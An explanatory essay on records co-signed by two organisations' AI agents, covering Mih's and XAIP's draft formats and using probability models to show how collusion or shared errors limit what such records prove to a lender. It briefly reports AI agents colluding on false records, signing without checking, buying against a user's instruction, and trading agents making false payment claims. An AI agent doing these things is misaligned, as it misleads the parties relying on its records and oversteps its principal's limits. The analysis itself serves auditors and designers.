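# Records Signed by Two AI Agents: What They Prove When the Signers Might Collude

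## What a record signed by two AI agents contains

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation by doing things such as ordering goods, operating other software, moving money or handing work to another agent. When the agents of two organisations do business, each side normally keeps its own log. A jointly signed record is instead a single account of the exchange that carries both agents' digital signatures, or two linked signed statements that together serve the same purpose. Engineers published several designs for such records in 2026. These records would help settle disputes between the two parties, but it is less clear how much they prove to an outsider, because the signers may share an operator, a developer, an underlying model or a reason to lie.

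Suppose a buyer's agent orders a data-cleaning service from a supplier's agent for $40,000, payable in sixty days. Both agents later sign a record that the supplier delivered the service. The supplier wants its money sooner, so it takes the record to a lender and asks for an advance against the unpaid invoice. If the supplier did the work, the buyer owes $40,000 and the lender can expect to be repaid from that money. If the supplier did not do the work, the invoice may be worth nothing, and the lender may discover this only when the buyer refuses to pay or turns out to be a company with no money and no business.

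The lender is the relying party, the outsider who must decide whether to believe the record. An auditor, a court or another agent could also be in this position. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) is likewise designed for someone who may have taken no part in the interaction and may trust neither operator. When a buyer and a supplier fall out, each wants a record that holds the other to its word. The lender sees a buyer and a supplier who agree, so it worries instead that they may be colluding.

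### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word hello into a string that begins 2cf24dba. If the word is in quotation marks, the string begins 5aa762ae. Because any change to the file changes the hash, two agents can sign the hash of a contract instead of the contract itself. A lender who later receives the contract can hash it and compare the result with the signed hash. The hash alone does not reveal the text, but anyone who can guess the text can test the guess by hashing it.

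A signer needs two linked keys to make a digital signature, one private and one public. Software combines the private key with the record to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record, and the check fails if a single character has changed. The signature ties the record only to a key, so the lender needs something else, such as a certificate from an authority it already trusts, to tie the key to a company. A thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

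A transparency log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or alter them without detection. The parties enter the hash of their record and get a receipt that lets any outsider confirm the entry is in the list. If one of them later produces an altered record, its hash will not match the one in the log. The log operator typically sees only the hash, so it doesn't know whether anyone did the work the record describes, such as cleaning a database.

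### The exchange in Mih's draft

*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes an exchange that ends in two linked signed statements. Steven Mih, who works at the company Action State Group, published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless the author renews them. The IETF lists this one as an individual submission, so no working group has adopted it, and it is not a standard. The steps below come from the July 2026 version. Mih has since revised the draft, and version 03 is dated 28 October 2026.

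Businesses exchanged signed receipts long before AI agents existed. Mih objects that the existing schemes establish that a message was sent and received, but not what the recipient then did about it. The new exchange is meant to cover that action too.

The record begins before any work starts, when the buyer's agent signs a statement of what it wants and on what terms, here the cleaning job at a price of $40,000. The statement names the supplier and includes a hash of the request, a timestamp, a validity period and a one-time number that stops anyone from passing off an old request as new. The buyer cannot later credibly deny the request or its terms.

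The supplier's side then verifies which organisation the buyer's agent belongs to and checks the request against fixed constraints, such as a price ceiling or a list of approved customers. These rules always give the same answer for the same input. Both checks have to take place where the action would take effect, and the supplier's agent must not act without a verified request unless its operator has explicitly allowed exceptions.

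Next the supplier's agent signs its own statement, the action record. This contains the results of the constraint check, the outcome, and the hash of the buyer's request, which links the two documents. Mih allows eight outcomes: executed, blocked, denied, timeout, errored, deferred, expired and escalated. A refusal therefore leaves the same kind of record as a delivery. The supplier may issue only one action record for each request. If it signed "denied" for one audience and "executed" for another, comparing the two records would expose the violation.

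Mih requires the action record to include a hash of the whole rule set as it stood at the time and a result for every rule in it (pass, fail, or not evaluated, with a reason). If the supplier leaves out an awkward result, the gap is visible. The supplier should also record a hash of the data used to evaluate the rules, but this is not mandatory. The lender can use the record to check whether the supplier's own rules entitled it to take the order, but not whether the supplier cleaned the database well, or at all. The record's only evidence of the cleaning is the word "executed", written by the supplier's own agent.

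In the last of the four moves, each party acknowledges the other's statement with a further signature. Mih defines an acknowledgment as a record that the statement was received, not that its contents were agreed to, so the buyer's signature here does not mean it accepted the service. A buyer who disputes the outcome does so in a later record that links back to this one. The lender may therefore hold a complete record, with every signature valid, showing that the buyer ordered the service, the supplier stated that it performed it, and the buyer received that statement, but with no statement from the buyer that it got what it ordered. The lender would have to ask for a separate acceptance, and also ask whether a dispute followed, since the supplier chooses which documents to bring.

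Finally, Mih recommends, but does not require, that the parties anchor the statements and acknowledgments by entering them in a transparency log. An unlogged record still binds buyer and supplier to each other, but Mih writes that "anchoring is what makes it evidence for everyone else". The log entry also helps if someone steals a key. If a thief obtains the supplier's private key in September, an entry from July lets the lender establish that the signature predates the theft.

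Some exchanges are never completed. If the buyer's agent cannot produce signed requests, the supplier may go ahead alone under its own policy, but it must mark the record as having reduced assurance. Mih defines other markers for a request whose delivery nobody could confirm, a supplier that let the deadline pass, and a supplier that openly refused to countersign. A lender has to read these markers before counting signatures, because a file that looks like a joint record may contain only one party's half.

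A companion document, *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), specifies the format of the individual record. Its latest version, dated 24 November 2026, is also an individual draft, but Mih's company has published implementations in four programming languages and runs a public log. The document sorts records into three grades by how much the other party contributed. In the lowest grade, only the initiator's half is present. In the middle grade, the counterparty has acknowledged receipt. In the top grade, the counterparty's half contains "a substantive co-signed result", which is closer to what the lender wants. But a program that checks the grade derives it from fields in the record itself, one of which is a true-or-false flag. It does not open the counterparty's half or verify the signature on it. A lender that sees the top grade still has to obtain the buyer's half, check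 its signature and read what the buyer signed.

The companion draft also separates "dispatched", for an action the agent started without seeing the result, from "confirmed", for one whose result it observed. An agent may write "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the response it received, which prevents it from reporting a mere attempt as a success. Mih notes that the hash shows only that the agent saw certain bytes, and the outside world may not be in the state they describe. Similarly, when an organisation imports records of old events in bulk, the log entry proves when each record was added, but the date of the event is still the organisation's own claim.

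### One set of fields under two signatures

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, by a developer who publishes as xkumakichi (2026), uses a different construction in which both parties sign the same set of fields. The caller is the party that delegates the job, which in the example is the buyer's agent. The executing agent, here the supplier's, carries out the job and may use a tool such as a cleaning program. The executing agent must sign, while the caller's signature is recommended but optional.

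In the June 2026 version xkumakichi listed nine signed fields. The version of 2 July, the latest, adds a format number and so has ten:

| Field | What it records | What the caller can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| formatVersion | Version of the format | A fixed value |
| agentDid | Identifier of the executing agent | Which agent it hired |
| callerDid | Identifier of the caller | Its own identity |
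| toolName | Name of the tool or service | Whether this matches its order |
| taskHash | Hash of the input | Can recompute it from what it sent |
| resultHash | Hash of the output | Only if it received the output and hashed it |
| success | Whether the call met the executing agent's own criterion | May never have observed it |
| failureType | Kind of failure, empty if none | May never have observed it |
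| latencyMs | Time from start to completion, in milliseconds | May never have observed it |
| timestamp | Time of completion | The executing agent supplies it |

The entries that matter most to the lender, "resultHash" and "success", are among those the caller may have taken on trust. xkumakichi states that the caller's signature means it accepts the record as representing a job it delegated. The signature does not by itself imply that the caller saw the result or checked the success field, unless the people who run the system define and enforce such checks. The success field is true if the call satisfied the executing agent's criterion, so a supplier that counts a job as successful when its program exits without an error message may honestly write "true" for a badly cleaned database.

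This can happen because nothing in the mechanism forces the caller to check anything before it signs. The executing agent fills in the fields and sends the finished text to the caller's signing software, which returns a signature. The caller's private key never leaves its own system, and the caller may decline to sign. In the July version, xkumakichi recommended that the caller at least confirm that the record names it, that the tool is the one it asked for and that the hash of the task matches the input it sent. A caller that signs whatever it receives, xkumakichi writes, "adds attribution but no verification". The recommended checks cover the caller's order but not the result.

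Other details limit what the $40,000 lender could learn from such a receipt. It has no field for a price. The sum would appear, if at all, in the input that was hashed to produce "taskHash", and the lender would need that input to find it. Each receipt covers one attempt to run a tool, so a large cleaning job might produce thousands of receipts, none of which would state that the supplier fulfilled the contract. The hashes are also only as reliable as the software that makes them. Some early XAIP programs cut them to 16 characters, so about four billion trials would turn up two different inputs with the same hash. The current version requires all 64 characters.

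The two designs are weak in different places. In Mih's, each party signs what it can state, and the buyer's signature does not cover the delivery. In the XAIP design, the buyer's signature covers the delivery, but the buyer may know nothing about it. In both cases, the lender needs to find out what the buyer's agent examined before it signed. The IETF lists both Mih's draft and xkumakichi's as individual documents that no working group has adopted, so the lender also cannot assume that the next pair of agents will use either format.

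### What an agent did and what software it ran

Engineers use the word "attestation" for two different things. Mih's statements attest that one agent requested an action and another performed it. Remote attestation supplies verifiable evidence about the integrity of the software and hardware at the other end of a connection. Mihalcea (2026) explains in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* that the usual check on who is at the other end gives no assurance of that integrity. For AI agents, Jiang and Wang (2025) propose in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* that the evidence cover the models, tools and policies as well as the underlying platform. They also propose that it be renewed during long sessions, because all of these can change while the connection stays open.

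Good evidence of this kind would show the lender that the supplier's agent ran a particular model and cleaning program on a machine that nobody had tampered with. The supplier could still have cleaned the wrong table. Mih treats the two kinds of attestation as separate layers that a company may combine. Combining them has some value because it ties the supplier's log to a known system, but according to a draft filed with the IETF on how to do this, a self-reported action is still self-reported.

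The term "mutual attestation" can also mislead. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the step in which two agents prove their identities to each other before they start work. That step produces no record of a delivery. The proposal does include an identity card that a lender could use. The card binds an agent to its developer, code, operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. With both agents' cards, the lender could see whether the buyer and supplier list the same operator.

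### How both signers can be wrong

Suppose the supplier never cleaned the database, but the lender holds a record of the cleaning with two signatures. The lender's software confirms that both signatures are valid, the hashes match and the log contains the entry, exactly as it would if the supplier had done the work. The failure occurred before or during the signing, and it could have happened in three ways.

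Common control means that one person or organisation commands both signers or holds both keys. The supplier's owner might register a second company, give it an agent, and have that agent order $40,000 worth of cleaning, all without an accomplice. Common control can also arise without fraud, when one hosting company runs both agents and keeps both keys on the same server, so that a single intruder or faulty program can sign for both. xkumakichi notes that two signatures do not establish two independent observers if the signers share a process, an operator or the management of their keys. The XAIP format permits the caller and the executing agent to have the same identifier for jobs that involve no delegation. A lender can easily spot a shared identifier, but two different identifiers are poor evidence of two different owners, because one owner can create as many as it likes.

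In a common error, two separate, honest signers back the same false record because they independently make the same mistake. The cleaning program might crash halfway through and still send a message that the job is complete. The supplier's agent reads the message, the buyer's agent reads a copy, and both sign. Mih describes a hostile variant in which an attacker forges the response on its way to the agent, and the agent honestly records an event as confirmed when it never happened. The two agents might also run on the same model and misread a contract clause in the same way. In these cases, checking the database would help the lender, but searching the company registers would not.

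Two signers collude when they both sign a record without proper grounds, whether by open agreement or by a habit that forms between them. In an open agreement, the buyer and supplier invent the delivery and share the lender's advance. The signature scheme does not protect against this, as xkumakichi says outright of XAIP. The habit is harder to recognise. A buyer's agent that has signed for two hundred deliveries from the same supplier may have stopped opening the files, and the supplier's agent, which never gets a complaint, may have stopped checking its output, without either proposing anything to the other. The lender could establish that the companies have different owners and that the agents run on different models, and still hold a signature from a buyer's agent that did not open the files.

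## The case that a second signature adds real evidence

Without a joint record, a buyer and supplier who disputed the $40,000 cleaning job would each bring their own log. Mih objects that an interested party writes each log and can alter it afterwards, both without the other side's assent. If a payment goes through twice or a delivery never happens, the evidence is two self-interested accounts that may conflict.

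Separate logs can fail to connect an agent's action to its instructions, even when nobody has altered them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer saw a valid access token, a digital pass that the customer may have approved weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stayed inside the agent provider's system. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records. Fortune notes that it would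 not expressly require anyone to link different companies' records.

### What the signers can no longer deny

Non-repudiation means that someone who signed a text cannot later credibly deny having signed it. Mih treats the certificate behind each key as the limiting factor, since a joint record can be no stronger than the tie between the key and its owner. Accepting whatever key the other side presents at first contact does not meet the draft's requirements. Even with a good certificate, a signer may claim that a thief used the key or that the agent had no authority to commit the company. The companion draft on the record format leaves the question of authority to the relying party, so the lender would need its own rule for which keys may bind the buyer.

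A supplier could get part of this benefit alone by signing its own log and entering the hash in a transparency log, which would make later edits detectable. But the supplier could have written anything it liked in the original log, and the buyer could still say that it never placed the order, that the price was $25,000, or that it never heard the outcome. The buyer's signed order rules out the first two claims, and its acknowledgment rules out the third. The supplier also loses the ability to deny its own claim, because if the database turns out to be untouched, the buyer holds the supplier's signed statement that it did the work.

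### Signing against one's own interest

The lender also wants to know whether the cleaning took place, and the buyer's signature is evidence that it did. By accepting the cleaned database, the buyer gives up its best reason for withholding $40,000. If the supplier had not done the work, a buyer with no side arrangement would lose money by signing and gain nothing. The supplier's own statement is weaker evidence because the supplier profits from it whether it is true or false. American courts use similar reasoning when a witness cannot testify. They may admit the witness's earlier statement if it was so contrary to the witness's financial interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

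A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is how many times more likely the signatures are if the record is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that suppliers write "executed" for 98 of every 100 jobs they complete and for 20 of every 100 they do not. The ratio for the supplier's statement is 98/20, or about 5. Suppose also that buyers sign an acceptance for 90 of every 100 completed jobs but only 2 of every 100 uncompleted ones, because each false acceptance costs them money. The ratio for the acceptance is 45. If each party decides independently what to sign, the lender may multiply the two ratios. The pair of signatures is then about 220 times more likely for a completed job than for an uncompleted one, and most of that strength comes from the buyer's acceptance.

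The buyer's other signatures are less useful to the lender. Its signed order is good evidence of the price because it commits the buyer to that price. The buyer risks little by signing an acknowledgment, because it can still dispute the outcome afterwards. The parties' interests may also conflict on one entry in a record and coincide on another. Buyer and supplier want different prices, but both may prefer an earlier delivery date if it brings the supplier's revenue and the buyer's tax deduction into the same year. In that case, their agreement on the price is better evidence than their agreement on the date.

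### Refusals and unfinished exchanges

Suppose the buyer's agent asks the supplier to add patients' health records to the cleaned file, and the supplier's rules forbid it. The supplier signs a record marked "denied" that identifies the rule, and the buyer's agent acknowledges it. Mih counts this record as evidence that the supplier's controls work, and as stronger evidence than the supplier's own log, because the party that was refused also signed it. The buyer cannot later claim that the supplier never answered. If the buyer keeps making forbidden requests, the suppliers can prove that too, and Mih tells companies to expect their requests to affect their reputation.

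An ally of the supplier could send forbidden requests to help the supplier collect refusals. The ally would lose almost nothing by being refused, since it never wanted the work done. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a refusal when the supplier turned down a paying customer with a real order than when it turned down a stranger who asked once and went away.

The companion draft requires a record of every outcome because a file containing only successes cannot prove that any control ever stopped anything. Mih acknowledges in the draft's November version that nobody can tell from the existing records whether this requirement was met, since a record the supplier never made leaves no trace in its files. A second party helps because, if the supplier discards an embarrassing refusal, the buyer still has its own signed request and may also have the supplier's signed answer.

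Exchanges that break off also leave evidence. If the buyer's agent sends a signed request and gets no signature back, it can log its half with one of the markers for unfinished exchanges. The marker for unconfirmed delivery is the weakest evidence, because the supplier may never have seen the request. A missed deadline or an open refusal to countersign is stronger evidence, though Mih ranks both below a signed refusal of the work, which records a decision by the supplier. A company is not penalized for declining to deal with a stranger before any request has obligated it, but Mih thinks one that repeatedly leaves exchanges unfinished should lose reputation.

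The buyer's half is still only the buyer's claim unless someone else can confirm that the request arrived. For parties that are not online at the same time, Mih allows a relay, a service that stores and forwards the signed statements and issues delivery receipts. The relay does not read the statements, and it must enter the hashes of its receipts in a public log. It can confirm that a message reached the supplier, but not what the buyer requested or what the supplier did in response.

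A dishonest party would rather deal with a counterpart that never insists on signatures. Mih guards against this by requiring advance permission and a reduced-assurance marker for unsigned requests. If a signed request names the wrong organisation, or its hash does not match the action, the supplier must refuse it and record a denial. A lender can then distinguish a request that failed its checks from one sent by a customer whose software could not sign.

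The first version of Mih's draft, dated 6 July 2026, required the supplier to identify each rule whose result it reported, but not to report on every rule. The revision of 19 July added that requirement and the hash of the whole rule set, both of which Mih credits to Schrock. Without the hash, a supplier that limited new customers to $30,000 of credit when it took the order could later claim that the limit had been $50,000. To spot an omitted result, the lender would also need the rule set itself, because a hash does not list the rules. A company could keep a list of results without any counterparty, but a buyer that holds a copy has its own reasons to look for gaps.

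### Business receipts and payment records

AS2 and AS4 are older standards that companies use to exchange orders, invoices and other business documents over the internet. Under AS2, the sender can sign a file, and the receiver's software can return a signed receipt containing a hash of what arrived. If the hashes match, the receiver cannot plausibly deny having received that exact file. Mih points out that AS2 does not require the supplier to verify the customer's organisation at the point where the work would take effect, and that the receipt does not include the results of the supplier's rules or whether the supplier did the work, refused it or passed it to a human.

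For the lender, only the supplier's statement improves the evidence. The buyer's acknowledgment in Mih's exchange means no more than an AS2 receipt. The older standards also let a buyer send its acceptance of the work as another signed message, and X12, the American set of standard business messages, includes an acceptance certificate for this purpose. A lender with a signed acceptance certificate has better evidence of delivery than one with every signature in Mih's exchange but no acceptance.

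Google's Agent Payments Protocol is mainly useful at the start of a deal, when the question is what the customer authorised. According to Fortune, its records can show what information each participant received if someone disputes the transaction. In the shirt case, the agent's provider would need to sign a record that ties the customer's account to a specific agent and task. The customer would first approve a version of the task that other companies' systems can enforce: search for fifteen minutes, buy nothing, and do not pass purchasing power to another agent. The retailer and the payment service could then check these limits before acting.

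The customer wants a refund and the retailer wants to keep the sale, so a record that both have to accept would settle much of their dispute. A similar record of the cleaning order would make it harder for the buyer to tell the lender that its agent had acted without permission, but it would not show that anyone cleaned the database.

### Joint records as a source of reputation

Mih also expects joint records to help strangers judge an agent by its past dealings. Mih writes in the July draft that each completed exchange yields "the highest-assurance evidence class a reputation predicate can consume". A reputation predicate is a test that a program applies to an agent's past records. Mih covers these tests in another companion draft, and a program that runs them can require a minimum grade of evidence.

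The record-format draft grades records on several independent scales. One has three grades for the counterparty's contribution. Another covers logging, because two parties may sign a record that nobody has logged, or log a record that only one of them signed. A third gives a higher grade to a control that directly observed the action than to a report from the program that carried it out. If a record's grade on the counterparty or logging scale is higher than its contents support, the checking program must report the discrepancy and lower the grade.

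None of these scales measures whether the two signers are independent of each other. The July draft's security section covers eight hazards, including stolen keys, replayed requests and floods of requests that take a lot of work to check, but not collusion. The omission matters more for reputation than for disputes. In a dispute over $40,000, one side's gain is the other's loss, but two agents building up a history both benefit from another completed deal, so neither signs against its owner's interest. Two companies could exchange an invented $10 job every hour and have more than 8,000 top-grade records within a year. The argument from motive is therefore weakest for reputation, the use for which Mih ranks joint records highest.

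Mih also has a business interest in these records, as founder and chief executive of Action State. *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) describes the open-source tools the company announced in October. One of them, EvidenceBook, gives each party its own signed history. The buyer records what it requested and paid, and the supplier records what it accepted and reported delivering. Comparing the two histories can reveal conflicts and gaps without a central authority that holds everyone's data.

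In that article, Mih makes a more modest claim than the one about reputation, that preserving a record does not establish that it is accurate or that it captures every action. Gillin also writes that EvidenceBook verifies that reported events occurred, but two signed histories alone cannot establish this. Countersign, another of the tools, adds a signature from Action State after checking the form of the evidence, but does not certify that the claimed outcomes happened.

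### What remains if the signers collude

Suppose the buyer and supplier invented the cleaning job to obtain the lender's advance. The lender can still establish which keys signed, which organisations the certificates link to those keys, the exact text they signed, and a date by which that text already existed. A buyer with money in the bank may therefore have to pay the debt it falsely accepted, although a shell company with no assets loses nothing by signing. Once an investigator compares the stated time of the cleaning with the database's activity, neither party can quietly change its story.

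Mih claimed about this much in the abstract of the first version, writing that an outsider who trusts neither organisation could verify the record's integrity, its timing and both signatures. Thirteen days later, Mih revised the abstract to claim more broadly that the outsider could "verify the record end-to-end". The earlier wording is safer for a lender to rely on, because the signatures and the log support it whatever the signers intended.

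The lender can treat the second signature as evidence that the supplier cleaned the database only if the buyer had something to lose by signing. If the buyer is to receive a share of the advance, it will sign for 90 of every 100 uncompleted jobs, the same rate as for completed ones. The likelihood ratio for its acceptance then falls to 1, from 45, and the second signature gives the lender no evidence about the cleaning.

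## The case that two signatures prove agreement and not truth

A lender that knows the buyer will share the advance can ignore the buyer's signature. Usually the lender only suspects this, and must decide how much a small chance of collusion should lower its trust in the record. In the security section of the XAIP draft, xkumakichi warns that a co-signature "does not establish that the record is true".

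The draft treats the caller's signature as independent evidence only to the extent that the executing agent does not control the ability to produce it, so two agents under common control do not count as two observers. But xkumakichi also calls it a security mistake to treat one-signature and two-signature records alike, because an executing agent can fabricate a one-signature record alone. The draft leaves each relying party to decide how much the second signature is worth.

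### A small share of collusion

A simple model gives an answer. Suppose that both agents always sign a true record. If the record is false, the agents collude with probability c, and then both sign. Otherwise each agent signs by mistake with probability e, and a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. A false record then gets both signatures with probability c + (1 − c)e², where the first term covers collusion and the second covers two separate mistakes. Since every true record gets both signatures, the likelihood ratio is:

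1 / (c + (1 − c)e²)

Suppose e is 0.05, an invented figure, so an honest agent signs one in 20 false records. The ratio is 400 if the signers never collude, about 80 if they collude on one false record in 100, and about 9.8 if they collude on one in ten. In that last case, the supplier's signature alone would give the lender a ratio of about 6.9, so the buyer's signature adds little.

| Share of false records that come from collusion (c) | One signature | Two signatures | Three signatures | Upper limit |
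|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 20 | 286 | 889 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 80 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |

A second signature screens out honest mistakes much better than it screens out fraud. Suppose colluding pairs handle 100 out of 10,000 false records and sign all 100. Honest pairs sign only about 25 of the other 9,900, because both agents have to make a mistake on the same record. Colluders therefore account for four out of five false records with two signatures.

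Suppose nine in ten of the invoices suppliers bring to this lender are genuine. Before the lender looks at any signatures, the odds that an invoice is genuine are 9 to 1. For a co-signed invoice, the lender multiplies those odds by the ratio. If the signers never collude, about one co-signed invoice in 3,600 is false, and the expected loss on a $40,000 advance is about $11. If they collude on one false record in ten, one co-signed invoice in 89 is false, and the expected loss is about $450.

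The same correction applies to the earlier estimated ratio of 220 for a supplier's statement and a buyer's acceptance, because that estimate assumed each party decided independently what to sign. If the parties collude on one false record in 100, the ratio falls to about 63.

Honest agents make false claims even when they can check them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes trading agents that made false claims about payments they had themselves sent or received, although they could have checked a banking ledger. The agent had just looked up its inventory before 51.4% of the false claims and 15.9% of the true ones, but an inventory shows current stock, not whether anyone paid. The study could not establish whether the false claims came from poor record-keeping or misrepresentation. Either would put a false statement into a record, and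 a counterpart that checked no more carefully would sign it.

### The ceiling on added signatures

The supplier might try to reassure the lender with more signatures, say from a subcontractor's agent and a consultant's agent. If n agents sign, and a colluding group always supplies all n signatures, eⁿ replaces e² in the formula. That term quickly becomes negligible as n grows, and the ratio approaches 1/c. With collusion on one false record in 100, a third signature raises the ratio from 80 to 99, but further signatures can never raise it above 100.

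More careful signers run into the same limit. If each honest agent cut its error rate from 0.05 to 0.01, the ratio for two signatures would rise from 80 to 99. Halving the collusion rate c would raise it from 80 to about 134, even if the error rate stayed at 0.05. The lender therefore gains more from a signer who would refuse to join a fraud than from a more careful one, because refusing lowers c.

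Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, derived a formula of the same form for a problem in cryptography. Security software often needs a large prime number and checks a candidate with a randomised test. A number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of a wrong answer to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate, and more rounds don't reduce it because the faulty program passes every number in every round. Likewise, a lender can't reduce the risk of collusion by asking the same pair for more signatures.

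### Mistakes that both signers make

The formula so far assumes that honest agents make their mistakes independently. Condorcet made a similar assumption about voters in 1785, when he proved that a large enough majority is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that voters who do not influence each other are not necessarily independent. Voters who never meet may still read the same misleading witness report, or share a language and a method that lead them to the same wrong answer. Two agents likewise make the same mistake when both rely on a cleaning program's false completion message.

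The correlation r measures how far the two agents' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the agents always make them together. Without collusion, the probability that both sign a false record is:

e² + r·e(1 − e)

The first term is the probability of a coincidence, and the second is the extra probability that comes from shared causes. With e at 0.05 and r at 0.5, the sum is 0.02625 and the likelihood ratio is about 38, compared with 400 for independent mistakes. If one agent has signed a false record, the probability that the other signs it too is 52.5%, rather than the 5% it would be if their mistakes were independent. If r is 1, the ratio is 20, the same as for one signature. If the agents also collude on one false record in 100, the ratio at r = 0.5 falls from about 38 to about 28.

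A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 among models from three developers that judged which of two answers was better. Unanimity among models can also mislead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), when nine models agreed on a language task, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence would predict 99.99%.

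Whether more signers would help depends on the source of the correlation. In older models of correlated voting, some jurors follow an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought, but each vote still depends directly on the facts. Unless the correlation is too high, the probability of a correct majority still approaches certainty as the jury grows, only more slowly. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, objected that real jurors all see the same evidence in court. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, every juror may draw the same wrong conclusion. A larger jury can make up for members who misread the evidence, but not for misleading evidence. The probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and even a unanimous jury may be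 unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large it is.

The signatures on a joint record may rest on separate evidence or on the same evidence. If the buyer's agent opens the cleaned database and counts the remaining duplicates, it has its own evidence. If both agents rely on the program's completion message, they are like jurors who share one body of evidence. Suppose the program reports completion for every finished job and for one in every 100 unfinished jobs. However many agents sign on the strength of that message, their signatures are at most 100 times as likely to appear for a finished job as for an unfinished one. Collusion on one false record in 100 would impose the same limit, but here nobody has acted dishonestly.

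### Why agreement between witnesses can be convincing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes C. I. Lewis's 1946 argument that several unreliable witnesses can together make a story highly probable if they tell it independently. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Lewis compared such a match to drawing the one white marble from a huge lot several times in a row.

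Independent agreement may add the most credibility when the story is odd. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, examined "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses earns more confidence than a more plausible one would. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives a courtroom example. One eyewitness tells an unusual story that would clear the defendant, and the court suspects that it is invented. A second, independent eyewitness then tells a similar story. The court should compare how probable both testimonies are under each side's account of the crime. Two liars who had never spoken would be very unlikely to invent the same unusual story, so each testimony strengthens the other.

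In the XAIP format, the executing agent writes the record and the caller's software signs the finished text. The two parties therefore agree even on details that two people could hardly invent separately, such as a 64-character hash of the result and a running time in milliseconds. This agreement adds no evidence that the record is true, because both signed the same text. If the buyer's agent instead counted the deleted duplicates itself and wrote down 18,412 before seeing the same number in the supplier's account, the match would be good evidence that both had looked at the database, unless they had agreed on the number beforehand.

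By the philosophers' definition, two reports are independent if, once we know whether the event happened, learning that one report was made doesn't change the probability that the other was made. Collusion violates this condition. In the model with collusion on one false record in 100, the buyer signs about 6% of all false records but about 21% of those the supplier has signed, because the two colluded on some of them. The buyer's signature therefore multiplies the odds that the record is true by less than 5, whereas an independent signature would multiply them by almost 17.

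Independence alone is not enough either. Laurence BonJour held that agreement among independent witnesses could justify belief even if no single witness had any credibility. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. If two independent reports each leave the probability of an event unchanged, the pair also leaves it unchanged, because each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the product of the two is still 1. So if two agents sign every record they receive, their signatures don't change the probability that a recorded event happened, even if the agents belong to rival companies and have never colluded. If two independent reports each support an event, the pair supports it more strongly than either does alone. If the reports are not independent, the pair may support the event no more strongly than one of them does, and may even count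 against it.

Which kinds of separation matter to the lender depends on the threat. Claveau attributes to Bovens and Hartmann the view that pieces of evidence are varied to the extent that they do not share potential reasons for being unreliable, and two agents can share one such reason without sharing another. Agents with different owners but the same cleaning program share a source of error but not a motive to lie. If they have the same owner but different programs, they share the motive but not that source of error.

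A reputation service that scores how well an agent's records fit together still faces these questions. Two proofs, one by Bovens and Hartmann and one by Olsson, show that no measure of agreement can guarantee that the better-fitting set of reports is the more probable one, even if the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. Of the two sets of reports that Bovens and Hartmann constructed, one is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are more reliable. Some philosophers dispute the proofs' premises. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, with almost every established measure, better agreement usually goes with higher probability. Such a score may be a useful rule of thumb for honest traders, but fraudsters who write both halves of a record can make them fit perfectly.

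### When a second signature counts against a record

A second signature can lower the probability that a record is true unless honest pairs always sign, and in practice they often do not. The caller's signature is optional in the XAIP format, and a buyer may have old software, a cautious lawyer or no interest in the supplier's paperwork. Fabricators control both agents and want the record to look as strong as possible. Suppose honest pairs sign 60% of true records, and every false record comes from a fabricator who always supplies both signatures. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, so a lender that began 90% sure of an invoice should be only about 84% sure after seeing the second signature.

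In that market, a lender who gave less weight to records without a caller's signature would favour the fakes. That market is an extreme case. If some false records come from honest mistakes, 0.6 replaces the 1 at the top of the first formula, and the ratio falls below 1 only if collusion accounts for more than about 60% of false records. Such a high share is unlikely across all trade between agents, but more likely among the invoices of a supplier that several lenders have already turned down.

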